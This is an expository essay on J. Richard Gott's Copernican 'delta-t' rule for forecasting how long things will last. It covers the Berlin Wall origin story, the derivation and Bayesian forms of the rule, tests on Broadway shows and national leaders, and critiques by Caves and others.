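# J. Richard Gott's Copernican argument in Time Travel in Einstein's Universe (2001) and Welcome to the Universe (2016)

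## The argument before the books, 1969 to 1999

J. Richard Gott's Copernican argument is a way to estimate how long something will last using only how long it has lasted so far. Gott is an astrophysicist at Princeton University, known outside his field mainly for his work on whether general relativity permits time travel. He first published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 and returned to it in two popular books, *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001) and *Welcome to the Universe* (2016), the second written with Neil deGrasse Tyson and Michael Strauss. In its best-known application, Gott uses our species' age of about 200,000 years to give Homo sapiens a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

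### From places to moments

The premise is the Copernican principle, the assumption that your location is not likely to be special. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and astronomers later found that the Sun was one ordinary star in one ordinary galaxy. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, an article for *New Scientist*, adds the example of Edwin Hubble, who saw roughly equal numbers of galaxies receding from us in all directions, as someone at the exact centre of a great explosion would. Cosmologists preferred to assume that observers in every galaxy see the same thing. Gott argues that the principle has succeeded so often because few of the places where intelligent observers could find themselves are special, so any given observer is probably in an ordinary one.

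His own contribution was to apply the same reasoning to time. If something has a beginning and an end, only a small share of the moments when someone could observe it are very close to either. Unless you have reason to think otherwise, you are probably not observing it at one of those moments. Gott infers limits on how much longer the thing will last from this, and he calls the inference the delta-t argument.

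### The Berlin Wall

In the summer of 1969, between finishing at Harvard and starting graduate work at Princeton, Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, and he was there on holiday, not to see the wall go up or come down. He therefore treated his visit as a random moment in the wall's existence, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters are over, so its future is a third as long as its past. For an eight-year-old wall, this gave a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell in November 1989, 20 years after his visit.

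Gott's story about the Berlin Wall has changed a little over the years. In the 1993 paper he compared the 20 years the wall stood after his visit with 95% limits, which for a wall of its age at the time run from about two and a half months to 312 years. The 50% forecast, and the detail that a friend heard it before Gott left the wall, had appeared in print by November 1997, in the *New Scientist* article. Ferris (1999) then presented the 50% version in *How to Predict Everything*, published in *The New Yorker*.

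The Berlin Wall forecast is the origin of Gott's rule but only weak evidence for it. A 50% forecast should come true half the time, and Gott writes that he set out the logic for publication because the approach seemed to have worked. If the wall had come down in 1970, he might not have written the paper.

### Deriving the rule

In the argument, a thing's total longevity is the sum of its past longevity (how long it has already been observable) and its future longevity. Its one assumption is that the observation falls at a uniformly random point in the total, so past divided by total is equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1.

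Now take any positive number Y and ask how likely it is that the future will be more than Y times as long as the past. Each of these lines is equivalent to the one before it:

- future > Y × past
- total > (1 + Y) × past
- past / total < 1 / (1 + Y)

A uniformly random fraction lies below 1/(1 + Y) with probability 1/(1 + Y), so

**P(future > Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)**

With Y = 1, the thing has a one-half chance of at least doubling its present age. The chance of a future more than 3 times the past is 1/4, and the chance of one more than a third of the past is 3/4, so the chance that it falls between those limits is 50%. Gott used these limits for the wall. In the 1993 paper he switched to the 95% confidence level conventional in science, which raised the factor from 3 to 39. The future exceeds 39 times the past with probability 1/40 and exceeds 1/39 of it with probability 39/40, so it falls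 between the two with probability 95%. This is Gott's rule. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves, later the rule's most persistent critic, gives the limits for any confidence level f as (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the past. For 99% confidence, the factor is 199.

The formula's appeal is that it doesn't depend on the total duration, which nobody knows. That independence also creates a problem. Caves accepts the formula for an observer who knows only that something is under way, but he denies that it still holds once the observer has learned the thing's age, which Gott uses in every forecast.

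The 1993 paper also derives the formula a second way, which Demeter, a Hungarian physics student, sets out in *A kopernikuszi elv és annak következményei a múltunk, jelenünk és jövőnk dimenzióiban*. The derivation assumes many intelligent species, all dying out at the same constant but unknown rate λ. The ages of the surviving species then follow an exponential distribution, and so do the times they have left. We can write the past as −ln(r₁)/λ and the future as −ln(r₂)/λ, where r₁ and r₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. When we compare the two, λ cancels. The future exceeds Y times the past whenever r₂ is smaller than r₁ raised to the power Y. The probability of this is the average of r₁ raised to the power Y, which is again 1/(1 + Y).

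This checks the algebra, but it depends on not knowing λ. If the death rate is constant and known, a species' age gives no information about how much longer it will last. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland report in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott agreed when the point came up in *Nature* the following year. They read him as offering the rule only where we lack other information about how long the thing will last.

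### The 1993 figures

Gott published 95% limits for humanity and for human spaceflight. The 50% limits below follow from the same formula.

| | Age when observed | 50% limits on the future | 95% limits on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Wall (1969) | 8 years | 2⅔ to 24 years | 2½ months to 312 years |
| Human spaceflight (1993) | 32 years | 10⅔ to 96 years | 10 months to 1,248 years |
| Homo sapiens (1993) | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |

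For Homo sapiens, the limits imply a total lifetime of between 205,000 and 8 million years. Gott often compares this with the fossil record, in which mammal species last 2 million years on average, Homo erectus lasted 1.6 million and the Neanderthals 300,000. The match is less striking than it looks, because the upper limit is 39 times the lower and most plausible lifetimes for a species would fall between them. The comparison does show that our age so far is unremarkable. In an interview with the American broadcaster PBS, Gott observed that we are smarter than other species but have not been around much longer than a typical species, and suggested that as long as we stay on Earth we face much the same risks as they do.

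Gott's practical concern was the spaceflight forecast. He took the paper's publication as the random moment, and the upper limit counts only years of actual spaceflight, excluding idle periods. The limits change as the programme ages. By the time of the PBS interview it was 37 years old, and the range had become 11 months to 1,443 years. Both the original and updated upper limits are tiny compared with the one for the species. Gott concluded that people might well lose the ability to leave Earth long before they needed it, and that they should plant a self-supporting colony on Mars while they still could.

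Gott also made a separate estimate that counts people instead of years. According to Demeter, Gott's paper puts the number of humans born so far at about 70 billion, which implies with 95% confidence that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion are still to come. At the birth rate of the time, 145 million a year, it would take 12 years to reach the lower figure and about 19,000 years to reach the upper one. Gott thought an end as soon as 12 years away would require bad luck twice over.

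That is far short of 7.8 million years. The population has grown so much that most people so far have lived late in human history, so a random human is likely to come later than a random moment. If the premise is that you are a random observer (someone treated as drawn by chance from everyone who ever observes the thing), then births seem the better measure. Bostrom says explicitly in *The Doomsday Argument* that the argument must use births when the subject is our species. Humanity can reach both of Gott's upper limits only if births fall by a factor of about 400, to some 350,000 a year. The paper works through one possible case, in which the population grows exponentially to a peak and then shrinks exponentially. Births before and after the peak are then in the same ratio as the timescales of growth and decline, so the decline can be at most 39 times slower than the growth was. Given how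 fast the population has been growing, that leaves a future far shorter than the widely quoted 7.8 million years, which is 39 times the age of the species.

Gott also used the number of humans to estimate our chance of colonising the whole galaxy, which he put at about one in a billion. Colonisation would multiply the human population by roughly a billion, which would put you among the first billionth of all humans. By the same reasoning, he argues that a significant fraction of intelligent observers must still be on their home planets, because otherwise you would be unusual for being on yours. He thinks this explains why no extraterrestrials have colonised us.

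### Ends, weddings and special moments

Gott counts a thing as lasting until it ceases to exist or nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first. He needs the second condition because his argument makes an assumption about where an observation falls in the thing's lifetime, and no observation can fall in a period without observers. The distinction hardly matters for the Berlin Wall, but it does for Stonehenge, which Gott also saw for the first time in 1969, when it was about 3,868 years old. His rule allows Stonehenge up to 150,000 more years, and the stones could easily still be standing after the last observer has died. By Gott's definition, Stonehenge would have ended with that observer's death.

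For a related reason, Gott does not apply the rule to the universe. Intelligent observers arose only long after the Big Bang, so they could not have appeared at a random point in the universe's whole timeline.

The other exception he gave in 1997 is a friend's wedding. You cannot use the rule there to forecast the marriage, because the couple invited you precisely to see it begin. You could use it on your own relationship on the day *New Scientist* comes through the door, since the magazine's delivery has nothing to do with how the relationship is going. The same goes for your employer or your country. (For your own lifespan, he adds, you would do better with statistics on people who have already died.)

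The wedding example shows that you need more than a thing's age to make a forecast. You also have to know how you came to observe it, and judge that the reason has no connection with the stage it has reached. This is easy for a tourist at a wall. Bostrom fairly complains that Gott says too little about when the condition holds in practice, since whether it holds for humanity is open to dispute. Someone might argue that we live at a special moment, the age that invented spaceflight, genetic engineering and computers, and that these could give rise to new intelligent species, including machines, with far better prospects than ours.

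Gott had two replies. The first was that people make discoveries, and most people live in centuries when the population is high, so you should expect to live amid many discoveries anyway. The second was that if one of those discoveries secured a billion-year future, nearly all the observers in our lineage would come after it, and he asks why you are not already an intelligent machine or genetically engineered. By his own formula, the chance of finding yourself only 200,000 years into a billion-year run is about one in 5,000.

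The second reply works only if those machines belong to your reference class, the group from which you are supposed to have been randomly drawn. Gott takes for granted that they do. If you could never have been such a machine, the fact that you aren't one is no evidence about how many there will be.

### The Carter–Leslie argument

The physicist Brandon Carter reasoned from our place among all humans to limits on humanity's future before Gott did, but he did not publish the idea. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989, and Gott arrived at his version independently. People call all of these "the doomsday argument", but Carter and Leslie's version starts from a prior, the probabilities you already give to each possible total number of humans, and updates it on your position in the order of births. In Bostrom's example, you begin 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion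 humans in all and give 5% to a total of 200 billion. You then take into account that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. That rank is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so your probability for that total rises from 5% to about 98%.

Gott's rule doesn't use your own prior. Anyone who accepts that our species is 200,000 years old gets the same range, whatever they believed beforehand. (Gott showed in 1994 that a Bayesian calculation gives the same limits, but only with a prior that he specifies.) Carter and Leslie's update always moves you towards an earlier end, but as Monton and Kierland point out, Gott's rule can be more optimistic. Someone who thought our species had almost no chance of reaching a million years would give it one chance in five after using Gott's formula.

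## How Time Travel in Einstein's Universe restates and defends the argument, 2001

Gott wrote *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* after Laura van Dam, an editor at Houghton Mifflin, suggested that he write a book on time travel. The first four chapters cover time machines in science fiction, travel to the future, travel to the past, and a theory Gott developed with Li-Xin Li in which the universe starts with a loop in time and so creates itself. The fifth and last chapter, "Report from the Future", is about forecasting and fills the final 43 pages before the notes. According to the publisher's description, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, Gott included it because no book on time travel would be complete without a report from the future.

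In the preface, Gott (2001) calls the book "a personal story, not a history of science", and the last chapter deals with something he very much wanted to know, whether the human race will survive. In *Time travel*, a Princeton University article about the book, he said he would travel a couple of hundred thousand years ahead to find out, even if he couldn't come back. *Gott Time?* (Dumenigo, 2002) gives the figure as 200,000 years. That is the present age of the species, so by Gott's rule he would have an even chance of finding humans still alive.

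SpaceWar's *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001), a summary of the British edition, begins with Gott's 50% forecast for the Berlin Wall, then covers the 95% limits, the human race, *The New York Times* and the space programme. Caves counts more than twenty examples in the chapter, including the Pantheon, the Great Wall of China, Christianity, Oxford University, the New York Stock Exchange, the Third Reich and Gott himself.

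### From astronomy to everything else

Before he applies the Copernican principle to any of these, Gott appeals to its familiar successes in astronomy. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) calls the principle one of the most successful hypotheses in the history of science and refers readers to the 2001 book for the discussion.

This record is a good reason to treat your position as ordinary when you have no evidence either way, but a weaker reason to trust a forecast about our species. Astronomers could confirm that the Sun is an ordinary star by looking at other stars, but we have no other intelligent species to look at. We can check whether our moment in time is ordinary only by making forecasts and waiting. Gott accepts this, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a good scientific hypothesis is one that observation could prove false. He says this applies to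 the Copernican principle too.

### The Wall Street Journal list

On 20 October 1999 Rachel Silverman, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, interviewed Gott about the future of 14 famous things, and the paper published his forecasts on 1 January 2000. The 14 were Stonehenge, the Pantheon, Homo sapiens, the Great Wall of China, the internet, Microsoft, General Motors, Christianity, the United States, the New York Stock Exchange, Manhattan (meaning a city on the island), *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and Oxford University. Gott seems to have reused most of the list in his book. All but Stonehenge are among the examples Caves finds there, and Gott thanks Silverman in the acknowledgments.

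Each calculation divides and multiplies the subject's current age by 39 to get the lower and upper limits on its future. For *The New York Times*, at 149 years old, the book gives limits of 3.8 and 5,811 more years. Microsoft, founded in 1975, was 24 at the time of the interview, so its limits come to about seven months and 936 years.

By the time of the 2007 paper, all 14 things still existed and seven had outlasted their lower limits: the internet, Microsoft, General Motors, the United States, the stock exchange and the two newspapers. This only mildly supports the rule, because it had given each of them a 97.5% chance of lasting that long, and hardly anyone in 1999 would have predicted otherwise. The upper limits are centuries away, or much more, so for a long time the list can count against the rule only if something on it ends before its lower limit.

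Silverman also asked how long it would be until the next record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index, a question that could be settled sooner. The record, a fall of 554 points, had stood for 723 days. Gott told her to expect a larger fall, or the end of the index, between 7 November 1999 and 31 December 2076. The Dow fell 617 points on 14 April 2000, within that range.

Some of the book's other examples can only illustrate the rule, because the Third Reich and the Soviet Union had ended before Gott published it. His forecast for himself shows the rule's main limitation, its imprecision. He was 46.3 when the *Nature* paper came out, so the rule gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. Gott accepts that an actuarial estimate, a forecast from the recorded lifetimes of similar things, may well be more precise because it uses more data. He compares the two methods to a pair of X-ray telescopes.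 The first locates a source within a one-degree square, and the second narrows the location to a half-degree square inside the first. The second reading is more useful, but it doesn't make the first one wrong.

### The comparison with mammals

We know of no other intelligent species whose lifespans we could use to estimate our own. We do know how long mammal species last, and in the 2001 book Gott works out what we should expect if we are a typical one.

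Gott assumes that the lifetimes of mammal species follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 million years, as they would if a species ran the same risk of extinction every year. The chance of lasting at least another t million years is then e^(−t/2). It falls to 97.5% at t = −2 ln(0.975), or about 50,600 years, and to 2.5% at t = −2 ln(0.025), or about 7.4 million years. Gott rounds the lower figure to 50,000.

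In this calculation, a species' age does not affect its chance of lasting another t million years. For a species that has already lasted a million years, that chance is the chance of reaching 1 + t million years divided by the chance of reaching 1 million, or e^(−(1+t)/2) / e^(−1/2). This equals e^(−t/2), the same as for a new species.

So Gott has two estimates of how long our species will last, one based only on our age and the other only on other mammals. He calls the similarity between them "sobering". The first doesn't assume we are typical mammals, yet it gives us about as long as they get, despite our intelligence. He attributes this to the dangers we share with them on Earth, such as disease, climate change and ecological disaster.

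The agreement is closer at the top of the range than anywhere else:

| Chance that the species has ended | Gott's rule, age 200,000 years | Typical mammal species, mean 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | within 5,100 years | within 50,600 years |
| 50% | within 200,000 years | within 1.4 million years |
| 97.5% | within 7.8 million years | within 7.4 million years |

The two estimates differ by a factor of ten at the lower limit and seven at the midpoint. Their upper limits are close only because our species' age happens to be about a tenth of the average mammal species' lifespan. If we were a million years old, Gott's rule would give an upper limit of 39 million years, while the mammal calculation would still give 7.4 million. Gott is right that nothing in our age suggests we will far outlast other mammals. But his rule, which uses only our age, gives us a 50% chance of dying out in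 the next 200,000 years, while the mammal figures give less than 10%.

### The Bayesian version

*Nature* published one technical comment on Gott's 1993 paper, by P. Buch in 1994. According to Caves, Buch introduced a Bayesian treatment, in which you start with a prior for the total duration and update it on the age. Gott adopted this treatment in his reply and used it again in the 2001 book.

To get his own limits from a Bayesian calculation, Gott needs the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which makes the probability of a total duration T proportional to 1/T. This prior gives every tenfold range the same weight, so before you know a thing's age, a total duration of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years. Suppose you then learn that the thing has already lasted a time t.

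- The prior is proportional to 1/T.
- If your observation falls at a random point in the total, the likelihood of finding the age t is proportional to 1/T when T is at least t. It is zero when T is smaller.
- The posterior, which is the prior times the likelihood, is therefore proportional to 1/T² for every T from t upwards.

The area under 1/T² from t upwards is 1/t, and the area from (1 + Y)t upwards is 1/((1 + Y)t). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the total exceeds (1 + Y) times the age, which is the same as the future exceeding Y times the past:

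**P(future > Y × past, given the age) = 1 / (1 + Y)**

This is the formula from the delta-t argument, so the 95% limits are again 1/39 and 39 times the past.

Gott illustrates the calculation with a puzzle from Jeffreys's work. A traveller changes trains in a foreign town of unknown size, and the first tram he sees is number 100. He has to estimate how many trams the town has, assuming it numbers them from 1 upwards. Jeffreys's prior gives a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Gott reaches the same answers by assuming the traveller was equally likely to have seen any of the trams.

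Buch objected that if the tram is in your home town, you should favour larger towns in proportion to their size before you see any tram, because more people come from large towns than from small ones. This adds a factor of n, the number of trams, which cancels the 1/n in the likelihood. Seeing tram 100 then shows only that the town has at least 100 trams. Similarly, you are more likely to come across a long-lived thing while it lasts than a short-lived one, and if you allow for that, its age rules out only total durations shorter than that age.

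Suppose town sizes n follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. In his reply, Gott agrees with Buch if you know λ, but if you don't, he gives λ a Jeffreys prior as well and averages over it. The distribution for each λ is λe^(−λn) without the home-town weighting and λ²ne^(−λn) with it, and in both cases the average is proportional to 1/n. So when you have no idea how big a typical town is, learning that this one is your home town doesn't change the prior.

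Unlike the delta-t argument alone, the Bayesian version explicitly takes the age into account, so it produces a forecast for an observer who already knows how old the thing is. Caves disputes this derivation too. A drawback of the Bayesian version is that its result depends openly on the prior. Gott defends his choice of prior by saying that he doesn't know the problem's natural timescale, not that it has none. He argues that there are no records for intelligent species and their space programmes, and that any other prior would be speculation.

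But the mammal comparison provides a timescale. If the 2 million years that mammal species last on average is good evidence about us, that is a reason to reject the Jeffreys prior and use the right-hand column of the table instead of the left. Gott uses the mammal figures to check his result, not to calculate it. That makes sense only if our intelligence makes us so unlike other mammals that their record is weak evidence about us, but he explains the match by saying that we face the same dangers they do. The Copernican principle can't settle whether the mammal record is good evidence about us.

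### Colonies and time machines

According to SpaceWar's summary, Gott wants human spaceflight to have one goal: improving our chances of survival by colonising space. Colonies could help because a catastrophe on one planet need not reach another, and Gott later estimated that even one colony might as much as double our long-term prospects. His rule can't support the advice by itself, because it uses only the age of the species and would give the same limits just before and just after a colony landed on Mars.

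Gott uses the rule to argue for urgency, because a young space programme may not last long. In the PBS interview, *J. Richard Gott III*, he recalls people in the 1960s who wanted to put off going to the Moon until the 1990s, when it would be easier. By the 1990s it was harder, because governments were willing to spend less. A self-supporting colony would be safer from such decisions, he says, since the colonists would vote to continue it.

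Gott doubts that we will take the advice. His argument about home planets implies that a significant fraction of all humans will be born on Earth, so we probably won't leave in large numbers. In 2007 he estimated the chance of a more modest outcome, that people will be born on at least one more planet. Treating the Earth as tram number 1, he used Jeffreys's reasoning to get 50%. (The formula is only approximate for such a small number. Adding up the same probabilities over whole numbers of planets gives 39%.) He describes the result as a warning that we may fail, rather than a forecast.

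Gott applies the same reasoning to time travel. Only a supercivilisation could travel into the past. In the Princeton interview, he explained that going back a single year by his own method would need a machine with half the mass of our galaxy. If many civilisations grew that powerful, you would expect to be living in one. Gott concludes that very few do, and that time travel to the past, if it happens at all, must be rare.

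### Reception

The physicist Sean Carroll, then at the University of Chicago, reviewed the book for *Physics Today*. Carroll (2002) thought that limits this wide would be of little help to investors or planners, but that the method was a useful check on the temptation to assume that things will carry on as they are. He doesn't discuss whether the reasoning behind the forecasts is valid. In his example, the internet, then 33 years old, would last another 10 months to 1,320 years. The upper limit should be 1,287 years; Carroll seems to have multiplied by 40 instead of 39.

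An unsigned review on the personal website Cloggie, *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe*, contains the same slip and is much harsher. The reviewer enjoyed the time travel but thought Gott could have left out the last chapter, partly because humans are special in many ways, so the principle may not apply to them. Gott can accept that humans are special, because his premise is about when you are observing the species, and even a special species can be observed at an ordinary time. The objection does have force if what makes us special also changes our risk of extinction, because then we know something about our future beyond what we can infer from our species' age.

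## Tests and objections between the two books

Gott began testing his rule on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published it. He took the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows that *The New Yorker* listed that week, phoned each theatre to ask when its show had opened, and used the answer to set 95% limits on the rest of the run. By the time he described the test to Ferris for *How to Predict Everything*, 36 had closed. The count was 37 in the 2001 book, according to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, and 40 in Gott's 2007 paper on spaceflight. It reached 42 in the 2016 book, according to an article quoted in the MetaFilter thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017). All 42 closed within their limits, although the limits are very wide:

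| Show | Days open by 27 May 1993 | 95% limits on the rest of the run | Actual further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Marisol* | 7 | 4 hours to 273 days | 10 days |
| *Kiss of the Spider Woman* | 24 | 15 hours to 936 days | 765 days |
| *Oleanna* | 226 | 6 days to 24 years | 234 days |
| *Miss Saigon* | 777 | 20 days to 83 years | 2,803 days |
| *Cats* | 3,885 | 100 days to 415 years | 2,663 days |

The two shows still open in 2016 had already outlasted their lower limits, so their forecasts can fail only if the shows run past their upper limits. Gott points out in the 2016 book that he could be wrong about both and still be right at least 95% of the time. If each forecast independently has a 95% chance of being right, 42 out of 42 would be right about 12% of the time, so his perfect score so far isn't remarkable.

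A larger test covers the 313 heads of state and government in office on the same day. As of the 2007 paper, 295 of the forecasts had proved right, 17 had proved wrong and one was undecided, assuming that nobody would stay in office past the age of 100. Of the decided forecasts, 94.6% were right, very close to the rate expected under the rule.

In September 1993 Landsberg, Dewynne and Please used Gott's rule in *Nature* to predict that Britain's Conservative government, then 14 years old, would last between 4.3 months and 546 years longer. The Conservatives lost power 3.6 years later.

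Gott also used Bill Clinton's presidency to compare the rule with better-informed forecasts. Clinton had served 127 days, so the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. A forecast based on the records of earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 more days. Adding the constitutional limit on terms and the chances of re-election narrowed the range to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more days.

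### What the counts can show

These results are good evidence that the limits hold for about 95% of a whole group. On an ordinary day, a few members will be very near their beginning, a few very near their end, and most in between. The rule should therefore work well for any group whose members started at a fairly steady rate. Gott calculates that it would be right for 96% of the people alive in May 1993.

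The rule would be right more often at some ages than at others, and Gott says it does best for the middle-aged. For a one-month-old baby, it gives a 97.5% chance of death within 39 months. That forecast will be wrong for nearly every baby, but babies are a small enough share of the population that the rule is still right for 96% of people overall. So even when the rule is right for most members of a group, its limits may not be reliable for one member whose age is known, which is the way Gott uses them for Homo sapiens.

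A poor forecast can also count as a success if its limits are wide. Caves checked on *Cats* on 30 November 1999, when it had run for 6,263 days. Under the rule, it then had an even chance of running for at least another 17 years and one chance in five of running for at least another 68. It closed about nine months later, which still counts as a success because the lower limit was only 160 days.

In a similar case from baseball, Gott told a journalist in 1996 that the Chicago White Sox would probably win their next World Series after at least two years but before 5077 (Glanz, 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). They won in 2005. Caves calculated that Gott's rule had given them only a 10% chance of winning by then, compared with 26% if every team had the same chance each season.

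There is some evidence that age can help predict individual cases. Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle studied 2,256 leaders and found that time spent in power was the best predictor of how much longer a leader would stay, which Gott cites in his favour. But this finding comes from the records of leaders, and the records of some other things show the opposite. John Q (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, complains that the debate has overlooked survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such records. Labour economists, for example, want to know how long spells of unemployment will last.

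### The missing prior

Caves's main objection is that being at a random moment doesn't tell you how long something of known age will last. In an example from his 2000 paper, terrorists lock you in a room and start a timer, and you know that poison gas will fill the room after 30 minutes. If you wake up and can't read the timer, you can reasonably think you are equally likely to be in either half of the 30 minutes. If you can read it and it shows that 20 minutes have passed, Gott's rule gives you an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, but you know you have exactly 10.

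You rarely know the total duration like this, but you may have a prior for it. Let S(t) be the probability, according to your prior, that the thing lasts at least a time t. If it has already reached age t, then

**P(future > Y × past, given the age) = S((1 + Y)t) / S(t)**

This is the fraction of things reaching age t that go on to reach (1 + Y)t. It matches Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t. For Y = 1, this means that half of the things that reach any given age must go on to reach twice that age.

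Caves concludes that the rule makes sense as a forecast only when you can't identify any time scale, meaning any typical length of time that affects when the thing will end. He thinks most of Gott's examples have one. Institutions depend on people, so the length of a generation or a human life affects how long they last. In 1993 Gott's rule gave *Nature*, then 123 years old, an even chance of publishing for another 123 years. If an established journal runs a constant risk of closing and lasts another 60 years on average, the chance is 13%. Caves argues that the calculation should include some such figure, though he doesn't defend 60 years exactly.

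### The bet on dogs

Dogs have an obvious time scale. The rule gives a 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 24 and a 41% chance of living past 29.4, which Gott's 2007 paper gives as the record age for a dog.

In December 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and had the list notarised. Six of the dogs were over ten. For each of these, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott could expect to come out $3,000 ahead, with only an 11% chance of losing money overall. (Caves's first paper gives the expected gain as $6,000, but the $3,000 in his 2008 paper is correct.)

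Gott turned him down. "I don't do bets," he told Physics World for *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He added that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the list. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age.

In the 2007 paper, Gott answers by applying the rule to all 24 dogs. In April 2000, all were still alive and had passed their lower limits, and only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, were young enough that they might outlive their upper limits. The rule would therefore be right for at least 22 of the 24, or 92%. He says you shouldn't apply it to only the youngest or oldest dogs, because they are "special by definition".

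Gott is right that the six oldest dogs are an unfair test of a claim about all 24 dogs. But Caves was asking what you should believe about a dog once you know its age, and how you chose the dog makes no difference. If you pick one at random and it turns out to be 12, it is no more likely to reach 24 than if you had gone looking for an old dog. Gott also says the rule should work for your own dog, since your dog is unlikely to be special, but that is reasonable only if you don't know how old it is.

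The bet also shows why the counts of shows and leaders can't settle the argument. The rule scores at least 92% on the same 24 dogs, even though its forecasts for six of them were hopeless.

Gott's better reply is that you should use records where you have them, as we do for dogs but not for other intelligent species.

*Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, offered bets on younger things. The iPhone had been on sale for about three weeks, so Gott's rule implied a 97.5% chance that it would disappear within two and a quarter years, but it is still on sale. Gott could reply that the rule doesn't apply because people were talking about the iPhone because it was new, just as he refuses to use the rule at a wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last.

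### Finding yourself in a long-lasting species

Caves's second objection is Buch's point that you are more likely to come across long-lived things. Suppose that equal numbers of species last 1 million and 10 million years, and that they start at random times. At any moment, about ten times as many of the long-lived kind will be around, so the odds are 10 to 1 that a species you come across will last 10 million years. You then learn that it is about 200,000 years old. A short-lived species is ten times as likely to be about that age when you find it, which brings the odds back to even. Gott's 1/T likelihood accounts for what you learn from the age, but his prior leaves out the greater chance of coming across a long-lived species.

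With a wall or a Broadway show, the first step is ordinary sampling, because you could have arrived before it began or after it ended. That isn't possible with your own species, so applying the correction there requires the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. A forum post, *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, credits Dieks (1992) and Olum (2002) with this answer to the doomsday argument.

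In his 2007 paper, Gott repeats his reply to Buch about Jeffreys's trams, that the home-town weighting makes no difference when you have no idea how big a typical town is. In support, he imagines polling all observers and notes that in any town, half the trams are in the lower-numbered half. This is again a fact about the whole group, and it doesn't imply that half of the people who see tram 100 are in towns with at least 200 trams.

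Gott's calculation works because, for any given average town size, he makes larger towns more probable without changing the probability of that average. The self-indication assumption would also make larger averages more probable, because more people exist if towns are larger on average. The extra factor of n then remains after averaging and cancels the 1/n likelihood. So Gott's reply succeeds only if your existence is no evidence about which of these worlds you are in, and someone who accepts the self-indication assumption will deny that.

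He also replies to people who base their prior on what they know about humans. He says our species is likely to be more successful than the median intelligent species because we are here to ask the question. An estimate based on our own qualities already accounts for this, so considering our early position should make you more pessimistic, as Carter and Leslie argued.

### The geysers

Monton and Roush wrote about the argument in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001). In 2005 Monton added a note to that paper saying he now thought Gott was "mostly right" when you have no other information. He and Kierland published their defence the following year.

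Monton and Kierland ask you to imagine visiting a park full of geysers, knowing nothing about how long geysers erupt. Clocks beside two of them show that the first has been erupting for 10 minutes and the second for 10 years. You would be surprised if the second stopped while you watched, but not if the first did. They conclude that you should expect the second geyser to keep erupting for longer.

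The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that people who lack data on how long things last should collect it. Monton and Kierland answer that the data may be hard to get, and that people can still make a forecast in the meantime. They agree that real information should replace Gott's prior when it is available. A couple married for decades will probably stay together longer than one married for a few weeks, but not with the probabilities Gott's rule gives. For adults, greater age means less time left to live.

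Their main reply to the weighting objection is that Gott's prior can describe the geysers erupting now, instead of all the geysers there will ever be. That prior already allows for long eruptions being easier to come across, so you shouldn't allow for it again. This fits Caves's own mathematics, which shows that Gott's forecasts need a prior proportional to 1/T² for all geysers. Multiplying this by T, for the better chance of finding a long eruption in progress, gives 1/T, the Jeffreys prior. Both sides therefore accept the rule when you know of no time scale. They disagree about how often that happens and whether starting from the Jeffreys prior is reasonable.

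The geyser story supports Gott's general idea, that older things tend to have more time left, better than it supports his specific numbers. You might expect the older geyser to last longer because whatever has kept it going for ten years is probably still at work, and Monton and Kierland allow that this may be part of the intuition. But the story gives no reason to set the upper limit at 39 times the age, which Gott needs to get 7.8 million years.

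### A reply from 2026

The most recent contribution is Brewer, Lewis and Goodman's *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). They consider the version that counts births, in which you know your birth rank k and want to estimate N, the total number of humans who will ever live. (Caves says that a conversation with Brewer helped persuade him to publish his 2008 paper.)

They imagine a person called Alice and multiply the probability that someone with exactly her characteristics exists by the probability that she is the one selected from everyone who exists. Her characteristics include her birth rank, k, so she can occupy only one place in human history. If at least k people are born, adding more people later doesn't make her existence more likely. The first probability is therefore the same for any total number of people N that is at least k, and the second is 1/N. The self-indication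 assumption's extra factor of N appears only if her rank is left out. With her rank included, the 1/N from the selection step remains, so very large totals become less probable.

This depends on accepting the selection step. The statistician Radford Neal doesn't accept it, and on his approach Alice learns only that N is at least k. Brewer and colleagues reject his approach because, with the prior they use, it would let Alice conclude from her existence alone that there is a 99.9% chance that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

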